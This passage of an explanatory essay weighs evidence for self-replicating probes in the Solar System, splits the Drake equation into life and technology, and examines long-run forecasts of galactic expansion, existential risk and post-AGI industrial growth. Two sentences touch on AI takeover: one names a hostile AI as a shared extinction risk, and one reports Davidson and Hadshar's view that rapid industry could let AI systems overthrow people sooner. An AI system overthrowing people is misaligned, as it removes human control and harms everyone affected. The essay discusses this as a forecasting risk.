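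Observing the sky can still provide evidence that our existence can't, because a slow expansion should be visible long before it arrives if it uses enough energy for us to detect. Ignoring cosmic expansion, a front that started a billion light-years away and travelled at 10% of light speed would arrive 9 billion years after the first light from it. At 99% of light speed, it would arrive only about 10 million years after that light.

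Ivliev cites the G-HAT survey, which used infrared data from NASA's WISE space telescope to look for galaxies where alien technology had turned starlight into waste heat on a huge scale. The survey found no obvious case. This suggests that slow expansions that use a lot of energy are rare, but it doesn't rule out fast expansions or ones that give off little waste heat.

### How little of the Solar System anyone has searched

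The Hart–Tipler argument also assumes that we would notice the machines. This assumption is reasonable for a city on the Moon, but much less so for a dead probe among the asteroids. Ellery cites a 2012 analysis by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Ravi Kopparapu, who suggested that space missions had examined only a limited part of the Solar System closely enough to find an object 10 metres across.

The Moon is the most thoroughly surveyed place beyond the Earth. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed details as small as half a metre, and Ellery considers the images good enough to rule out artefacts on the surface. That seems fair for objects 10 metres across, but a probe the size of a large suitcase, like Borgue and Hein's, would cover only a pixel or two.

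Software can help with the search. Researchers trained a neural network on pictures from around the Apollo 15 site without specifying what it should look for, and it picked out the landing module as unusual. Other programs have been less reliable. One test, based on the assumption that natural landscapes look alike at different scales and artificial ones don't, marked regions of Mars as possibly artificial.

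Evidence can also disappear over time. Small impacts churn the Moon's soil and, by Ellery's figures, bury or destroy surface objects after roughly 40 to 80 million years, or up to 300 million for some materials. A probe that landed at a random time in the last 4.5 billion years would have less than a 2% chance of having landed within the last 80 million.

Other traces would be just as hard to detect. A starship like Daedalus that could brake would need 760,000 tonnes of helium-3, but taking that from Jupiter would remove only about a trillionth of the supply in the planet's upper atmosphere. Ellery also thinks mined asteroids would be hard to distinguish from natural ones.

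The absence of large equipment is more informative about working machines than about older ones. Ellery expects a probe watching us from nearby to need repairs every few centuries, using materials launched from the Moon. Nobody has seen a launcher there, so he infers that there may be no working probes nearby, and that impacts have erased any older equipment.

#### Isotopes on the Moon

Ellery proposes looking for nuclear waste instead. A factory on the Moon would need power during the two-week nights, and he thinks reactors fuelled with local thorium would supply it. Thorium-232 absorbs a neutron and decays into uranium-233, which splits into products including neodymium-144 and barium-137. An unusual ratio of thorium to either product could be a sign of an old reactor.

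There is a natural precedent at Oklo in Gabon, where groundwater and rich uranium ore formed a nuclear reactor about 1.8 billion years ago. Scientists recognised it because the ore contained too little uranium-235.

The evidence at Oklo was clearer than Ellery's would be, because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are the same element and ordinary chemistry hardly separates them. Thorium, neodymium and barium are different elements, so rocks can concentrate them by different amounts. The Moon has natural thorium anomalies, such as a buried mass of granite 50 kilometres wide on the far side. Measuring several isotopes of neodymium together would be more convincing than comparing different elements.

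The overall depletion would also be tiny. In Ellery's example, 1.5 million factories use 3 trillion watts, about the world's electricity consumption. They would burn almost 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year, and at that rate, using 1% of the thorium in the Moon's crust would take 25 million years. So instruments would have to find the waste itself. Finding none would be weak evidence against alien machines, because they could have used sunlight or never stopped at the Moon.

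### Can anyone test for quiet machines?

In his *quiet expansion filter*, Ivliev claims that no old, stable civilisation close enough to reach us became able to maintain an automated industry in space. He also claims that if one had, its machines would be small, scattered and mostly dormant, and would use little energy. He therefore recommends searching the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits for inactive artefacts, and nearby planets for faint anomalies, such as odd lights on the night side.

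Ivliev treats the absence of artefacts as evidence that nobody nearby crossed the threshold, but the quieter he expects the machines to be, the weaker that evidence is. He admits that quiet expansion may be hard to distinguish from no expansion.

His own numbers make the problem worse. A million to a billion outposts in a galaxy of about 275 billion stars would occupy between one star in 275,000 and one in 275, so most systems would have none. Ours might attract more attention because it has a living planet, but the absence of an outpost here would still be weak evidence against a programme of that size.

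Searches can test particular versions of the idea. Suppose there's a 50% chance that quiet machines are in the Solar System. If a search had a 1% chance of finding them if they were there, and it found nothing, the probability that they are there would fall only to 49.7%. If the search had a 90% chance of finding them and found nothing, that probability would fall to 9%.

The hypothesis as a whole is harder to refute, because Ivliev allows for either result of a search. Finding an artefact would support his prediction of quiet machines, while a thorough search that found none would support his claim that civilisations rarely reach the threshold. A galaxy glowing with waste heat from industry would count against him, because he expects few or no civilisations of that kind.

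Searches for alien machines are most useful when researchers report what they could have found. A survey of the Moon that could recognise any suitcase-sized machine on its surface would show whether one had landed there in the last few tens of millions of years. Finding a working factory that had copied itself would settle whether such machines are possible, but if the survey found nothing, engineers would still have to find out by trying to build one.

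## What does the gap change in long-run forecasts?

A forecast that "humanity will spread through the Galaxy" can mean that people will live at other stars, that human-made machines will work there, or that most thinking will take place there. Each of these could happen without the others. A mine run by simple robots at another star would extend machine reach but do almost no thinking. A large enough computer near the Sun could do more thinking than everyone alive without extending machine reach.

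### How one forecast gets read as another

Ellery's case for self-replicating probes includes Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁴ potential lives lost for each second of delay. That figure assumes that people live around every star. A probe that reaches a star and copies itself adds no people to the total unless they follow it or it raises them on arrival. Ellery avoids this problem by putting "human" in quotation marks and allowing the species to take any form.

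Two forecasters could agree about every future event and still report different risks because they define the risk differently. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, which includes "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life". If humans died out but intelligent machines survived, that extinction would not have occurred. Thorstad's own calculations count only human extinction, which would include this outcome.

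### One living planet, four with technology

Wright and colleagues show that life and technology already have different ranges. When they wrote in 2022, Earth was the only planet in the Solar System with obvious signs of life, but there was also working technology at Venus, Mars and Jupiter, where nobody lives. The list changes as probes arrive and fail. In 2024, for example, Japan lost contact with the only working Venus orbiter.

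Among the stars, astronomers usually expect the opposite pattern, with many living planets and few technological ones. This expectation comes from the Drake equation, a formula from 1961 for estimating how many civilisations in the Galaxy we could detect. Wright and colleagues split it into two equations, one for planets with detectable life and one for planets with detectable technology:

N(bio) = *R* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₚ × *f*ₗ × *L*_b

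N(tech) = *R* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₚ × *f*ₗ × *f*ₜ × *L*ₜ

*R* is the number of stars that form each year, *f*ₚ the share of them with planets, *n*ₚ the number of habitable planets for each of those stars, and *f*ₗ the share of habitable planets where life takes hold. *L*_b is how long that life stays detectable. In the second equation, *f*ₜ is the share of living planets that produce detectable technology, and *L*ₜ is how long the technology stays detectable. Dividing one equation by the other cancels everything they have in common:

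N(tech) / N(bio) = *f*ₜ × *L*ₜ / *L*_b

Suppose one in 1,000 planets with life produces technology, the technology lasts 10,000 years, and life lasts 4 billion years, about as long as it has on Earth so far. The ratio of planets with technology to planets with life is then 0.001 × 10,000 / 4 billion, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is one in 400 million.

Wright and colleagues point out that this calculation assumes technology stays on the planet where it began. If it spreads, the ratio must be multiplied by the average number of places each technological species reaches. In their most extreme scenario, where technology virtually fills the Galaxy, that number is about 10¹⁰, which raises the ratio to 25 technological sites for every planet with life.

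How far technology must spread to draw level with life depends on how long it lasts at each site:

| Lifetime of technology at each site | Sites needed per technological species to match the number of living planets |
|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 400 million |
| 1 million years | 4 million |
| 100 million years | 40,000 |
| 4 billion years | 1,000 |

The arithmetic shows that the Drake equation can't establish that technology is rarer than life, because the answer depends on whether technology spreads, but it isn't evidence that technology does spread. The factor of 10¹⁰ is an assumption that includes everything earlier sections found uncertain, such as copying, flight and the decision to launch. It also assumes that the machines keep founding new sites for the millions of years it takes to cross the Galaxy, though each site can fail after 10,000 years.

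The factor is also an average, so a few species could dominate it. If one technological species in a million reached 10¹⁰ sites and the rest stayed at home, the average would be about 10,000, and living planets would still outnumber technological sites by 40,000 to one.

Life could spread too, if travellers or machines made other planets habitable. Wright and colleagues expect this to be rarer than the spread of technology, partly because any life that travels by spacecraft brings technology with it, while technology can travel alone. Their ratio also doesn't show whether any minds are present, since an abandoned field of solar panels counts as much as a city.

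### Where would the thinking happen?

The historian Steven Dick suggested in 2003 that we may live in a *postbiological universe*, in which machines are the main form of intelligence. He reasons that culture changes much faster than biology, and that any culture that can improve its intelligence will do so, which he calls the Intelligence Principle. His suggestion depends on the existence of other intelligent species.

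Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, ask where such machines would settle. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) A living species needs a planet with suitable temperatures and chemistry, but a computer works best where it can easily get rid of heat. Halving the temperature doubles the maximum number of bits that a joule can erase, as in the proposal that civilisations might wait for a colder universe. The table compares four places, using the temperature of a black object with no heat source of its own. The value for interstellar space uses Ćirković and Bradbury's figures for starlight and background radiation near the Sun.

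| Place | Temperature | Erasures per joule, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's distance from the Sun | 280 kelvin | 1 |
| The Kuiper Belt, 40 times as far out | 44 kelvin | 6 |
| Between the stars in our part of the Galaxy | 3.5 kelvin | 80 |
| Far from any galaxy | 2.7 kelvin | 100 |

Starlight gets weaker towards the edge of the Galaxy. Far enough out, the Galaxy can be treated as a single point of light, so the temperature falls in proportion to 1/√*R*, where *R* is the distance from the Galaxy's centre. Efficiency rises in proportion to √*R* until background radiation stops the temperature from falling further. Ćirković and Bradbury therefore predict that advanced civilisations will move outwards, into what they call the *Galactic technological zone*. Exploding stars are also less common there, but the zone has an outer limit because matter eventually becomes too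 scarce.

The table suggests that most of the benefit comes from moving away from the star. Once a computer is in interstellar space, going to the outskirts of the Galaxy or beyond would improve its efficiency by less than 30%. Sunlight in the Kuiper Belt is 1/1,600 as strong as at Earth, so a sixfold gain in efficiency is useful only to a computer that carries its own fuel or has very large collectors. Today's chips also use thousands of times more energy than the theoretical minimum, so engineers can improve them a great deal before they need to move computers somewhere colder.

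Ćirković and Bradbury's prediction assumes that all advanced civilisations, whatever their origins, will tend to maximise the efficiency of their computing. They call this the most controversial of their assumptions. It is a claim about motives, and it is as hard to support as the claim that every civilisation would want an empire.

Ćirković and Bradbury's argument is still useful because it separates thinking from expansion. They expect advanced civilisations to resemble compact city-states that would gain nothing by scattering parts of themselves across the Galaxy, like Smart's inward-turning civilisations. Ellery's probes would seek out metal-rich systems, but Ćirković and Bradbury don't see the outer Galaxy's lack of metals as an obstacle, because they expect advanced civilisations to make heavy elements by fusion and use the energy that stars would have wasted. Both predictions could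 be right. Factories might be built where metals are plentiful while the largest computers moved to cold places, in which case the locations of one would reveal little about the locations of the other.

### Technology that outlasts its makers

Life on Earth probably has no more than a billion years left, because the Sun is getting brighter. Wright and colleagues argue that technology could last longer, since a machine doesn't need a habitable planet. Technology might also recover from a disaster that ended one civilisation. Survivors could preserve knowledge or rediscover it, and if there were no survivors, another species might eventually develop its own technology.

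Wright and colleagues even question how well we know the Earth's past. Geologists millions of years from now would find a clear mark of our time in the rocks but might be unable to tell that technology had caused it. We could have missed an earlier technological species for the same reason. Wright and colleagues claim only that the absence of such a species is hard to prove, not that one existed.

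A relic can last much longer than a working machine. Solar collectors on an airless world might stay recognisable for hundreds of millions of years after they stopped producing power. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) separates relics from technology that has to keep running. Running takes energy, and the total grows with time, so we should not expect long-lived active technology to be as common as the short-lived kind.

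Searches would nevertheless tend to find whatever lasts longest. According to *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021), signs of technology that lasted about 1,000 years would be detectable only if there were at least one in every nearby planetary system, or if they had all appeared at about the same time as ours. A few very long-lived signs would be much easier to find than many brief ones, though their makers might be extinct. Finding an ancient machine would therefore not show that machines usually last that long.

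The survival of machines would not guarantee the survival of humanity either. If self-copying machines at Proxima Centauri survived an event that killed everyone in the Solar System, humanity would be extinct unless people also lived at Proxima or the machines could and did raise new people.

Human settlements could protect the species, but only against disasters that don't affect them all. If ten settlements each had a 20% chance of dying out in a given century, and the risks were independent, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in 10 million. If they also shared a 1% risk, such as a hostile AI able to reach them all, the chance would be about 1%, and adding more settlements would hardly reduce it. An outpost with only machines shouldn't be counted among these settlements unless it can restore people.

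### How many minds, and what kind?

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many biological people, or minds run on computers, our supercluster of galaxies could support. With 10 billion people around each of its 10¹³ stars, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people. He assumed that computers around one star could carry out 10⁴² operations a second and that a human mind needs 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds.

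| Kind of mind | Minds per star | Minds in the supercluster | Lives lost per second of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological people | 10¹⁰ | 10²³ | about 10¹⁴ |
| Minds run on computers | 10²⁵ | 10³⁸ | about 10²⁹ |

The larger total is 10¹⁵ times the smaller one, so almost all of it depends on whether computer-run minds are possible and each counts as a life, which nobody can yet test. Even at one chance in a million, the expected number of computer-run minds is 10³², a billion times the biological total, so they still make up most of the estimate.

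Bostrom wrote in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* that neither the hardware nor the software for conscious minds in computers existed yet. The fastest supercomputers now exceed 10¹⁸ operations a second, more than he thought a human mind needed, but the software still doesn't exist.

#### Thorstad's criticisms

These totals describe what a region could hold, but a forecast should estimate what it is likely to hold. Thorstad argues that writers on existential risk often confuse the two. He disputes the claim that a small reduction in extinction risk has astronomical value, but his objections apply to any forecast that multiplies a region's size by the time available.

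Other risks also affect long-run forecasts. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate that the Milky Way could support 10²⁵ lives a century for 10¹¹ centuries, or 10³⁶ lives in all. But if humanity has the same chance *r* of dying out in each century, it can expect to survive only about (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries.

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected centuries | Expected lives at the Milky Way's capacity |
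|---|---|---|
| None | 10¹¹ | 10³⁶ |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 10²⁸ |
| 1% | 99 | about 10²⁷ |
| 20% | 4 | 4 × 10²⁵ |

Several prominent estimates of the risk this century are between 15% and 20%. Even the table's last row is based on the generous assumption that people fill the Galaxy immediately. Crossing it at 10% of light speed, with 500-year stops, would take about 6 million years. To have an even chance of surviving that long, a civilisation would have to keep its extinction risk below about one in 87,000 per century.

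Thorstad also objects to describing large changes as small ones. Bostrom has written that if humanity could live on Earth for another billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. But to have even a millionth of a percent chance of surviving that long, humanity would need a risk of no more than about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the estimates for this century. People today can perhaps reduce the risk over the next century or two, but they have little influence over the risk a million years from now.

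Thorstad's remaining objection is that populations don't automatically grow to fill the space available. Women now have about 2.3 children each on average, and the number is falling. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if it settled at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. Settlers might be just as slow to fill new planets. Thorstad takes a model by Christian Tarsney in which people spread at 10% of light speed, and gives each colony 1,000 years to mature before it sends settlers to a star five light-years away, which slows the front to 0.5% of light speed. In Tarsney's version, spending a million dollars on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. That threshold falls to about 0.15% in Thorstad's version.

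#### How far the criticisms reach

The usual reply is that the risk need not stay constant. Humanity may be living through a dangerous period that ends once it has spread out or has advanced AI to protect it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such safety is possible and a 10% chance that humanity lasts long enough to reach it. The expected number of lives is then 1% of 10³⁶, or 10³⁴, which is still more than 100 million times the figure for a constant 20% risk. A critic would have to be almost certain that lasting safety is out of reach to make the expected number small.

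Thorstad accepts that the argument works if the risk falls by many orders of magnitude and stays low, but he thinks this needs much more support than it usually gets. Someone who uses the reply to reach an expected 10³⁴ lives also believes there is a 99% chance that those lives will never exist. The expected number may matter a great deal to a person deciding how to spend money, but it poorly describes what will probably happen.

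Thorstad's point about population applies much less to machines. Falling birth rates don't limit software, which people or other software can copy in seconds. He acknowledges that digital populations designed to value expansion would be far more likely than people to approach the maximum. He draws the uncomfortable conclusion that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible might have to put the safety of future digital minds ahead of the welfare of future people. He leaves readers to decide whether to accept this conclusion or doubt the goal.

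### Fast industry and early claims

The forecasts so far cover thousands of years or more, but some researchers think decisions made within a few years of the arrival of advanced AI could shape what happens over that time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. It lists the challenges this would bring, including races to seize resources in space, new weapons, and digital beings that deserve moral consideration. It also argues that people can't leave all of these challenges to future AI systems, because some opportunities to act will close early.

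Research alone would not put machines in space. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, ask how quickly physical industry could follow. They expect three stages:

- AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold.
- Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories.
- Very small machines build things faster than large ones can.

Their estimate for the robots' initial growth comes partly from American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half that of the buildings and machines it uses. At that rate, industry that did nothing but build more industry would double in two years. They expect AI management to shorten this to about a year. As a cross-check, they imagine a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but the need to quickly build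 new factories lengthens the estimate again.

Davidson and Hadshar think energy would eventually limit growth on Earth. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet and needed 100 watts each, as a human body does, there could be 10¹⁴ of them, or about 12,000 per person. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when they wrote, so reaching the limit would take about 30 doublings, or 30 years at one doubling a year. They also expect experience to make robots cheaper. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, all 30 would take about six years (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on). Growth beyond that limit would require energy and materials from beyond the Earth.

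Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and name a serious weakness in it, which is that a factory needs many kinds of equipment and the kind slowest to improve could hold back the rest. The estimate also starts with all of Earth's industry in place. A seed factory on the Moon would have no steelworks, chip plants or chemical suppliers nearby, so a one-year doubling time on Earth doesn't imply the same for the Moon.

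The physicist Damon Binder, interviewed in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* (2026), also estimates roughly one doubling a year. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people at most mental work.) He uses tables of what each industry buys from the others and assumes that labour is free. He argues that competition would make it hard for anyone to hold back. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him thought his analyses showed that such growth was possible but gave little indication of how likely it was. The same applies to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, which leaves out regulation, public opposition and war.

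#### Who would get there first?

Fast growth could concentrate power. Suppose a country with 10% of the world's industry doubled its industry every year while everyone else's stayed the same size. It would overtake the rest of the world combined in just over three years. If the others copied its methods after two years and then grew equally fast, it would never overtake them. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a country could outgrow all the others combined, and why authoritarian states might have an advantage even if they were behind in AI. Davidson and Hadshar add that faster industrial growth could also let AI systems overthrow people sooner, because many ways of doing so require machines and factories.

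Such a lead would matter more in the Solar System than among the stars. New Horizons took nine and a half years to reach Pluto, so a ten-year head start is enough to put machines almost anywhere among the planets. At 10% of light speed, the same head start is one light-year, less than a quarter of the distance to Proxima Centauri, and a faster probe launched later could catch up. But whoever controlled most of the Solar System's sunlight and metals could also decide who launched anything beyond it.

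*How to make the future better* suggests limits on early claims. Countries could ban ownership of certain resources, cap how much anyone could own, or require international approval to use them. The limits could be temporary or take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

That trigger might leave little time. An industry that doubled every year would grow from 1% of the Earth's present economy to all of it in less than seven years. Much earlier limits, however, could discourage investment in an industry that barely exists. They would also need enforcement. The Outer Space Treaty already bars countries from claiming territory, but no country has yet had to give up a valuable piece of another world to comply.

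### What a forecaster should state separately

A forecast about distant machines combines several judgements, and readers can check them only if the forecaster states each one.

| Condition | What to state |
|---|---|
| Capability | Whether machines can travel, repair themselves and build complete copies, and by what date |
| Choice | Whether anyone able to send them will do so |
| Survival | How long the machines keep working and, as a separate figure, how long people survive |
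| Control | Who directs the machines once orders take years to arrive |
| Minds | Whether the machines have experiences that matter morally |

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that self-replicating probes become possible within 10,000 years, a 50% chance that somebody sends them if so, and a 40% chance that a line of machines lasts if they are sent. The chance of lasting machine industry at other stars is then 12%. If there is a 30% chance that people would still direct such machines, the chance of a lasting expansion under human direction is 3.6%. If there is a 25% chance that the machines would have minds that matter, the chance of a lasting expansion that includes such minds is 3%.

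These numbers are invented, but they show how one set of beliefs can produce headline figures of 12%, 3.6% and 3%. None of these figures is the chance that people will live at other stars. Forecasters must also estimate each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, because the steps affect one another. For example, a civilisation that had solved the problem of control would probably be more willing to launch.

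The question about minds also affects whether an expansion would be good. A billion distant factories whose machines feel nothing would matter only through what they do for people or other beings. But a billion badly designed machines that can suffer could be a disaster, even if they did their work perfectly.
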